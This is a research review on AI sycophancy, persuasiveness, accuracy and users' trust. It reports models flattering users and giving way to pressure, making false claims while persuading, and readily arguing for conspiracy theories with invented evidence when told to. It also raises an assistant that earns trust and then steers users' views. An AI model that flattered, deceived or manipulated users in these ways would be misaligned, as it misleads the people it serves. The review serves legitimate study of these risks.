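Sycophancy was still common in September 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations each. Another language model played a user who pushed for a particular answer over five messages, for example by insisting or by appealing to their own seniority. A model failed if it gave way without good reason, weighed the evidence unfairly or offered unearned praise, among other faults. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a test model fail, kept that one. About two thirds of the failures were mild.

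Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 7.4%. The models were evidently able to stick to the facts, but by default they often didn't. However, the instruction also made Gemini worse at responding to emotion. In a separate set of conversations, its replies ignored or mishandled what users had shared about their feelings 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested without making them colder. The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere.

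A fall in sycophancy as models became more capable would count against the claim that AI is getting better at persuading people faster than at helping them find the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the points each reply made for and against the user's initial leaning. Every model favoured the user's side on average. The earliest models did so somewhat less than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024 (a slight rise, with p = 0.136). In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. The difference between generations 2.0 and 3.0 was not statistically significant.

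The 54-model comparison covered only first replies, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of failures came later in the conversation. The comparison could therefore have missed changes in how well models resist sustained pressure. On the evidence available, sycophancy has stayed roughly level while models have become far better at mathematics and programming. That doesn't fit well with the simple view that more training on approval keeps making models more agreeable. It also suggests that better reasoning doesn't by itself make a model more willing to tell users they are wrong.

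A sycophantic model can still leave people better informed. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they were leaning on decisions such as investments and forecasts, then let some of them discuss the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The models gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, and on tasks with a correct answer they reduced errors slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the conversations to push people further toward their leanings. This didn't happen, probably because even one-sided replies contained something useful that people hadn't considered.

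Participants also rated a deliberately more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This suggests that developers would gain little by making models much more flattering than they already are, although the users who tried OpenAI's update before its release seemed to like it.

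## How persuasive has AI become, and has accuracy suffered?

Sycophancy is a side effect of training for approval. Researchers have also made models persuasive on purpose, and have measured how much each method adds to persuasiveness and how it affects accuracy. The largest such study, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments in Britain involved a total of 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. In conversations that lasted about nine minutes on average, the model argued for a position the researchers had assigned.

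### What makes a model more persuasive

Bigger models are somewhat more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same basic training in conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with an extra 1.8 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, while Grok-3, built with an estimated 12 times as much computing power, moved them by 9.1. An older GPT-4o from August 2024, thought to be the same size as the newer one, moved them by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the newer version led the older by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's post-training must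 account for most of that lead, though outsiders can't see what the company changed.

The team also tried post-training for persuasion. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no significant difference. A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations worked better. At each turn it picked one of at least 12 replies that the persuading model had drafted, which added 2.3 points on open Llama models. The smaller of the two Llama models rose from about 6 points to about 9, making a model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure, that post-training raised persuasion by up to 51%, seems to come from this increase.

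On commercial models the same method added only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much. Picking the best of several drafts is also a weaker way to use a reward than training on it. Nobody in this study used reinforcement learning to train a model on the persuasion score, so the 51% is weak evidence of how far a well-funded developer could get by doing so.

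Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts. The plainest told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and moved people by 8.3 points. The facts and evidence prompt moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques that campaigners think well of did worse than the plain prompt. These were moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

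Personalisation, which many people fear most, made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and some also received the participant's age, gender, party and ideology. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, prompt and training, had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the typical condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the average effect of these conversations was 26.5 points.

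### The number of claims

The successful methods all increased *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation (such as "unemployment fell last year", but not "we all deserve better"). The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The reward model also picked replies with more claims, although it had no instruction to favour facts.

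Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that, across eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The correlation between information density and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). The prompts also differed in more than the number of claims they produced, so a better test would make the same persuader use fewer claims.

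### Against debaters and fundraisers

That test came out of the contests with expert humans that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026). They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and in the contests over opinions they all used the facts-and-evidence prompt.

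The researchers gave the humans a good chance to compete with the AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performer won £1,000, and debaters could earn a bonus for each conversation, depending on how their effect compared with the AI's. The humans also included the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

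| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

While the other rows use an average of the AI's results over three experiments, the last row compares debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points. For the coaching, 43 debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation,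 but their persuasion effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

The researchers then limited the AI's speed and reply length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and keep its replies to about 54 words, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (give or take 1.7). Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, by nearly 12 points on each scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

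This is much better evidence for the information-density account than a comparison of prompts, but the restriction changed length and pace as well as the number of claims. In a joint analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which slightly strengthens the account. The experiments show that the AI can produce far more argument in the same number of turns, but not that its individual arguments are better, since competitive debaters drew with it when it was restricted to their pace. A spoken contest might also come out differently, because these debaters train to speak and here they had to type, with copying and pasting switched off.

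The advantage did extend to money. In the final experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and its donors gave more. People part with a bonus they have just received more easily than with their own money, but this helped the canvassers too.

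Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants for their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. More of the effect lasted over a shorter period in the earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

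### Why earlier studies found no advantage

These results seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven come from people who read a single message instead of having a conversation. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, so the near-zero average combines studies where AI was more persuasive with studies where humans were.

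Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained the variation. None made a significant difference on its own. When they analyzed all three together, conversations scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than single messages, a large difference, and the three factors explained 82% of the variation.

That second analysis deserves very little weight. It fits six numbers to seven studies, each with a different combination of model family, format and topic, so it would almost inevitably explain most of the variation. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4 after accounting for format and topic. The researchers warn that the analysis may be overfitted.

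Experiments that vary the format directly are more useful, but their results conflict. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written; for GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%. Their study deserves more weight here because its samples were much larger.

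Newer models also seem to do better against human campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that compared four models with a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of the models raised it by 20.3 points on average. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference. The models wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, far more than a short video can hold, so the comparison estimates what a campaign would gain by switching from videos to chatbots but doesn't show whether the models' arguments were better.

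The facts-and-evidence prompt was less reliable than the British results implied. Chen and colleagues copied it word for word and found no overall benefit. It cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7 and slightly increased the effect of the other three models. They tested only two issues, but a prompt that makes one company's model more persuasive can apparently make another's less persuasive.

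### What happened to accuracy

Across the three British experiments, the automated fact-checker used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, a pattern called the *persuasion–accuracy trade-off*.

| Change | Persuasion effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
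| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Most persuasive conditions instead of the average | +6.5 points | −13.7 points |

The facts-and-evidence prompt also made the models' claims much less accurate. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in the next.

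The number of claims rose as accuracy fell, so the percentages alone don't show how much true and false information people received. At 25 claims per conversation and 62% accuracy, someone talking to the newer GPT-4o heard about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones. At 10 claims and 78% accuracy, they would have heard about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. The prompt roughly doubled the true information people received and more than quadrupled the false information. Whether a listener ends up better or worse informed also depends on which claims they remember and how much those claims matter, which these counts don't measure.

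Professionals also rated only 198 of the messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the biggest falls in accuracy were in other models. If GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o cite more obscure facts, which are harder for the checker to confirm, it may have marked some true claims as inaccurate. This probably doesn't fully explain a 16-point drop within one model, but the exact sizes of the drops are less certain than the sample of 466,769 claims suggests.

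### Did the false claims do the persuading?

A trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy could arise because falsehoods are more persuasive than facts, which would always put an honest model at a disadvantage. It could also arise because a model makes more mistakes when it has to keep producing claims. An honest model could then be just as persuasive, as long as it had enough true things to say.

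Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt (a difference of −0.7 points, not significant). This is weak evidence on its own, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, too little to have much effect either way. But across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

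The expert contests support the same conclusion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated about equally with changes of opinion. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims left people feeling they had learned a lot just as often as true ones did.

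So inaccuracy looks like a by-product, though commentators have not always made this clear. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* described AI as equally persuasive when telling the truth or lying. That fits the data, but "lying" implies an intention nobody measured. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain was more careful, noting that neither of the two large studies published in December 2025 claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

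False claims can still do harm as a by-product. If they persuade as well as true ones, then the ten or so false claims in a conversation with the newer GPT-4o helped it persuade people. The British prompts suggest that each claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion. Slowing the AI reduced its effect by 4.2 points and removed 25 claims, or about 0.17 points per claim. On those figures, deleting ten false claims would make the model between 1.7 and 3 points less persuasive, though replacing them with true ones should avoid that loss. This is a rough calculation from correlations, because nobody assigned true and false claims at random, but it suggests that honesty would make an AI at most a few points less persuasive, and that the loss would be smaller for a model that knows more or checks its facts before using them.

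It also fits the simple selection model, in which a judge rewards truth and appeal together. Here the appeal is the amount of evidence. Listeners reward more evidence but can't judge how good it is, so nothing in a process that selects for persuasion protects accuracy once true claims become harder to find than false ones.

### Opposite sides of the same election

Accuracy also depended on which side a model had to argue for. Lin and colleagues published the other large study of December 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in *Nature*. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 and then talked to a model that argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers told the model to be respectful and to stick to facts.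 The conversations slightly increased support among people who already favoured the model's candidate, and increased it more among people who had opposed that candidate.

The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, published alongside the study, describes short conversations of three rounds of messages, with arguments tailored to each participant's stated preferences. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertising. Effects were larger still among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, ahead of those countries' 2025 elections. The largest effect was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. One plausible reason is that most voters had heard less about psychedelics than about Trump and had weaker opinions to begin with. PsyPost's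 *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again, which Scientific American says was a month later.

As in Britain, models that used evidence were more persuasive than those that didn't. But models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Rand, the pro-Trump model was the least accurate. Vargiu and Nai, who wrote the commentary, think this kind of persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge, even when they are told to be truthful.

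The by-product account needs an addition, because pressure to persuade can't explain the gap between the two sides when the models on both had the same instructions and the same pressure. If a model has fewer accurate facts to draw on for one position, whether because its training text contained fewer or because fewer exist, and must supply evidence at the same rate, it will make more errors on that side. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference. Two voters could use the same model, with the same instruction to be factual, and one could receive a noticeably less accurate account because of the candidate the model was promoting.

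### Are newer models less accurate?

Some of the British results suggest that the most recent and largest models are less accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years before GPT-4.5. The newer version of GPT-4o was also far less accurate than the older one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call this decline concerning.

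Their other results count against a general decline in accuracy. Among the open models given the same training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate as well as more persuasive. GPT-4.5's accuracy was also 56% in one experiment and 72% in the next, under the same type of prompt and with issues from the same pool, so these accuracy figures are weak evidence of a trend across three or four models.

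Later models haven't consistently continued the decline. In the expert contests, which ran into May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, although all were instructed to lead with information. A model's developer and training seem to matter more than its release date. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the Llama models' accuracy by about five points without making them less persuasive.

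The clearest falls in accuracy came when researchers pushed one model harder to persuade. For example, the facts-and-evidence prompt lowered the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%. All eight prompts told the model to persuade, so none of these figures, including the 78%, shows how accurate the models are when someone simply asks them about an issue. Researchers could find out fairly easily by having each model explain an issue without taking a side, then fact-checking its answers the same way.

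## Does AI persuade better when it is right?

False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. That doesn't settle whether an AI persuades better when its conclusion is true, because it can argue for a true conclusion with invented evidence or for a false one with accurate claims.

There are good reasons to expect AI to persuade better when it is right. A true conclusion usually has more and better evidence behind it, and strong arguments move people more than weak ones. Someone defending a falsehood is also more likely to contradict themselves. But a persuader who is free to lie can invent the evidence that would convince a particular listener. If the listener can't check it during the conversation, it may work as well as real evidence, or better.

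### Evidence changes minds

Much of the support for the hopeful view comes from an experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person had offered. Belief fell by about 20%, even among people with entrenched views, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

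In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it lowered belief. The ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The effect did not detectably change when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or had it write about half as much, though these comparisons could have missed differences smaller than about six points. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the effect fell to 3.8 points. In a second experiment, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4.

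The effect doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found it even when people thought the AI was human. The effect also appears soon after an event, when there is less evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that an AI reduced belief in new conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk.

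In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford thinks results like these are good news for human rationality. He was responding to the two large political studies of December 2025, in which evidence worked better than techniques such as moral reframing. He argues that if AI changes minds by the same means people use, persuaders have to work with the facts that exist, and whoever's case fits those facts best has the advantage in the long run. He acknowledges that rival camps might invent facts for their models to use, or corrupt the institutions that produce facts, but he expects people to stop trusting models that keep lying. He adds that people will also hear from the other side, and that society has lived for centuries with the possibility of books full of lies.

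The debunking experiments support his premise much better than his conclusion. They show that people respond to evidence, but the AI argued only for the accurate side in all of them, so they don't show whether people would respond less to fake evidence.

### The same AI arguing for the conspiracy

In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans whose belief in it started between 25 and 75 out of 100. The theories were nearly always false. The researchers' instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

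| Model | Shift when arguing against the theory | Shift when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 points | 23.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 points | 16.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 points | 20.9 points |

The five rows average 17.2 points against the theories and 17.1 points for them. Individual models differed, but there is no sign of a general advantage for the truth. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

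Claude, Gemini and Grok moved people seven or eight points further than the standard GPT-4o, on average, both when arguing for a conspiracy and when arguing against one. Whatever made them more persuasive seems to have worked as well for false positions as for true ones, although the researchers recruited these participants separately and the newer models wrote about twice as much. Making more false claims didn't obviously help. Claude moved people furthest when arguing for a conspiracy, yet it made false claims 41% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

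Large individual shifts, which the averages don't show, were more common when the AI argued against a person's theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when the AI argued for the theory. Many people came to think their theory might have something to it, while a smaller number gave theirs up almost entirely. Some of this may reflect the limits of the scale, since someone who starts at 65 has room to fall 40 points but not to rise 40. The newer models produced the same pattern, so it is probably not a fluke.

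Participants did not seem to penalise the AI for misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy, and said it gave them more new information. A pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found slightly better ratings when it debunked the conspiracy. These mixed ratings give little reason to expect that people will notice within a single conversation that an AI is lying.

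### Corrections and public posts

The researchers corrected everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy. They explained in writing that the AI had probably used false information, and then a second AI with the full transcript rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, then dropped to 10% after the correction.

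Few people misled outside an experiment will be corrected so promptly and thoroughly. Participants who were misled and then corrected also ended closer to their starting belief, 5.8 points below it in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, compared with 12.1 and 12.9 for those who heard only the case against the theory. The two kinds of conversation weren't identical, but some effect of the false arguments may have remained after the correction. Because the corrections came immediately, nobody knows whether AI-induced conspiracy beliefs would last two months, as the effect of debunking did.

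Debunking a theory had a much clearer advantage over arguing for it in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by just under nine points, which could be chance, and Gemini's effect was smaller.

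The advantage held even among people whose private belief hadn't moved toward the AI's position. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false, because being found to be wrong would damage their reputation. Nobody published anything, so this is evidence about intentions.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a conspiracy fell from 11.9 points to 4.55, while its effect when debunking one was 10.98 points, not significantly different from before. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model could evidently recognise and avoid many falsehoods.

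The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model kept only 64% of its earlier effect. The paper attributes most of the fall to the model's failure to comply, but by these figures the weaker arguments account for slightly more of it. The researchers didn't preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory.

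An accurate model can still mislead by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, as the news channel does in Tarsney's example, and checking each claim would catch little of this. Even without the accuracy instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in conspiracies by about 11 points.

The instruction is easy to add and seems to barely weaken an honest persuader, so it is an attractive safeguard, but whoever writes the model's instructions can leave it out. Developers can also build similar behaviour into the model itself, as GPT-5.2 shows. Told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations,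 so capable models don't automatically behave this way. Further training may also remove such behaviour, as it removed the safeguards from the version of GPT-4o used in the first experiment.

### A quiz with known answers

The quiz run by Liu and colleagues included a comparison group who answered alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The corresponding figures for human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, were 78.0% and 62.4%.

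Claude therefore reduced accuracy more when misleading people (15.1 points) than it improved accuracy when helping them (12.2), but it had much less room to help. Out of 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without a persuader, and Claude corrected 12 of them (41%). About 70 would have been right, and Claude made 15 of them wrong (22%). The table shows the same calculation for the other persuaders, counting only the net change. DeepSeek v3 was tested in a follow-up that replaced the forecasting questions with ones on finance and conspiracy theories, where people answering alone got 75.3% right.

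| Persuader | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 34% | 23% |

By this measure, every persuader did better when arguing for the truth. The advantage was more than two to one for humans, a little under two to one for Claude and about one and a half to one for DeepSeek. This advantage may come more from what the quiz takers already knew than from the quality of true arguments. Someone who knows that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* is hard to persuade that the answer is *The Ballet of the Swan*, a painting that doesn't exist. People who would have answered wrongly were often guessing, so they may have been easier to persuade.

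People also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers did not decline significantly. Claude's overall success rate with a person dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after that person had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. This supports Stafford's expectation that lying erodes trust, at least when people know enough to catch the lie.

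Losing people's trust can make an honest AI less persuasive too. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was told not to fabricate evidence and defended the consensus view of economists, but it persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased.

### When does being right help?

Permission to lie explains much of the variation among the conspiracy experiments, but it can't explain why the quiz showed a clearer truth advantage, because Liu and colleagues also told the models in the quiz that lying was acceptable. Listeners' prior beliefs explain it better. Many quiz takers already knew the answer, whereas the conspiracy experiments included only people who were unsure. Each of those people had also picked a theory they found at least partly credible, so the false side started with some appeal.

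Later experiments on trust in AI advisers support this explanation. Jones and colleagues estimate a truth advantage of about one percentage point with listeners who are 50% confident in their initial answer, and about 17 points with those who are 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were confident and right, and so resisted being misled.

Some of the advantage may also come from which answer the model already favours. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded better when defending positions they already favoured, although their arguments for the opposite side tended to get higher quality ratings. On well-studied questions a model usually favours the true answer, so an advantage for its preferred answer would look like an advantage for the truth. If a model has learned something false, the same tendency would make it more persuasive when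 arguing for the false answer.

When the listener is unsure and the AI is free to lie, the best estimate of the average truth advantage is about zero. The two GPT-4o experiments make an advantage of more than about four points unlikely, though individual models such as Gemini may exceed that. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate produced an advantage of about six points, or three counting only conversations in which the model would argue either side. The advantage is largest when listeners already know the answer, but people usually ask an AI for help because they don't know it.

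## Can people learn when to trust an AI adviser?

People who can't judge an argument may still be able to learn whether its source is reliable. If they stopped listening to AI advisers that misled them, those advisers could no longer persuade them, and AI couldn't stay much better at persuading people than at helping them find the truth for long. This would take *calibrated trust*, which means relying on an adviser as much as its accuracy warrants.

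*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that people will easily learn when to trust an AI adviser. People tend to accept what they hear unless something prompts doubt, such as hesitation or an obvious stake in the outcome. A person who speaks fluently about a hard subject usually knows something about it, and one who helps patiently is giving up time. A language model is fluent and patient with almost no effort, whether or not it is right, and it has no obvious stake. Maynard accepts that people might learn to look for other signs, much as they learned to discount advertising during the twentieth century.

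### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of learning in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly reasoning puzzles, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. This measured how far people relied on the adviser after its earlier record.

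In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation with GPT-4.5. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, it persuaded over 95% of them if it had been right every time on the earlier questions, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4.5's record then made no visible difference, as it persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them.

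The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the last test much harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint. Among those who had conversations, the adviser succeeded this often:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
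|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied far less on the adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, their trust didn't detectably follow the advisers' records. They relied slightly more on the adviser that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.351). This comparison included only 97 people, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

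Everyone in the 67% gave up a correct answer, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. They had good reason to trust an adviser that had been right four times out of four, but that trust misled them. This is a small laboratory version of the problem Barnes had imagined, in which an assistant earns trust where users can check its answers and then shapes their views where they can't.

Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, so a good record could add little more trust. Experience mostly changed how much trust people withdrew when feedback showed them the adviser's mistakes.

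### Noticing errors without losing trust

Participants caught some mistakes without help. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the adviser changed people's answers in the first four rounds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had just heard four false arguments were no warier in the fifth round. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Their reluctance to blame the adviser made some sense, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

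This also limits the protection the truth advantage offers. The advantage was large only among confident people and appeared only in conversation. When the adviser gave just a hint, people accepted false answers about as often as true ones. Conversation seems to expose weak arguments, but it also makes an adviser more persuasive. On the final question of the third experiment, where the adviser was always wrong, it convinced 42% of people through conversation and 17% with a hint.

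Even people who said they distrusted the adviser often followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its answer. They also thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest errors on physics puzzles may still be good on other subjects, while one instructed to mislead may not be.

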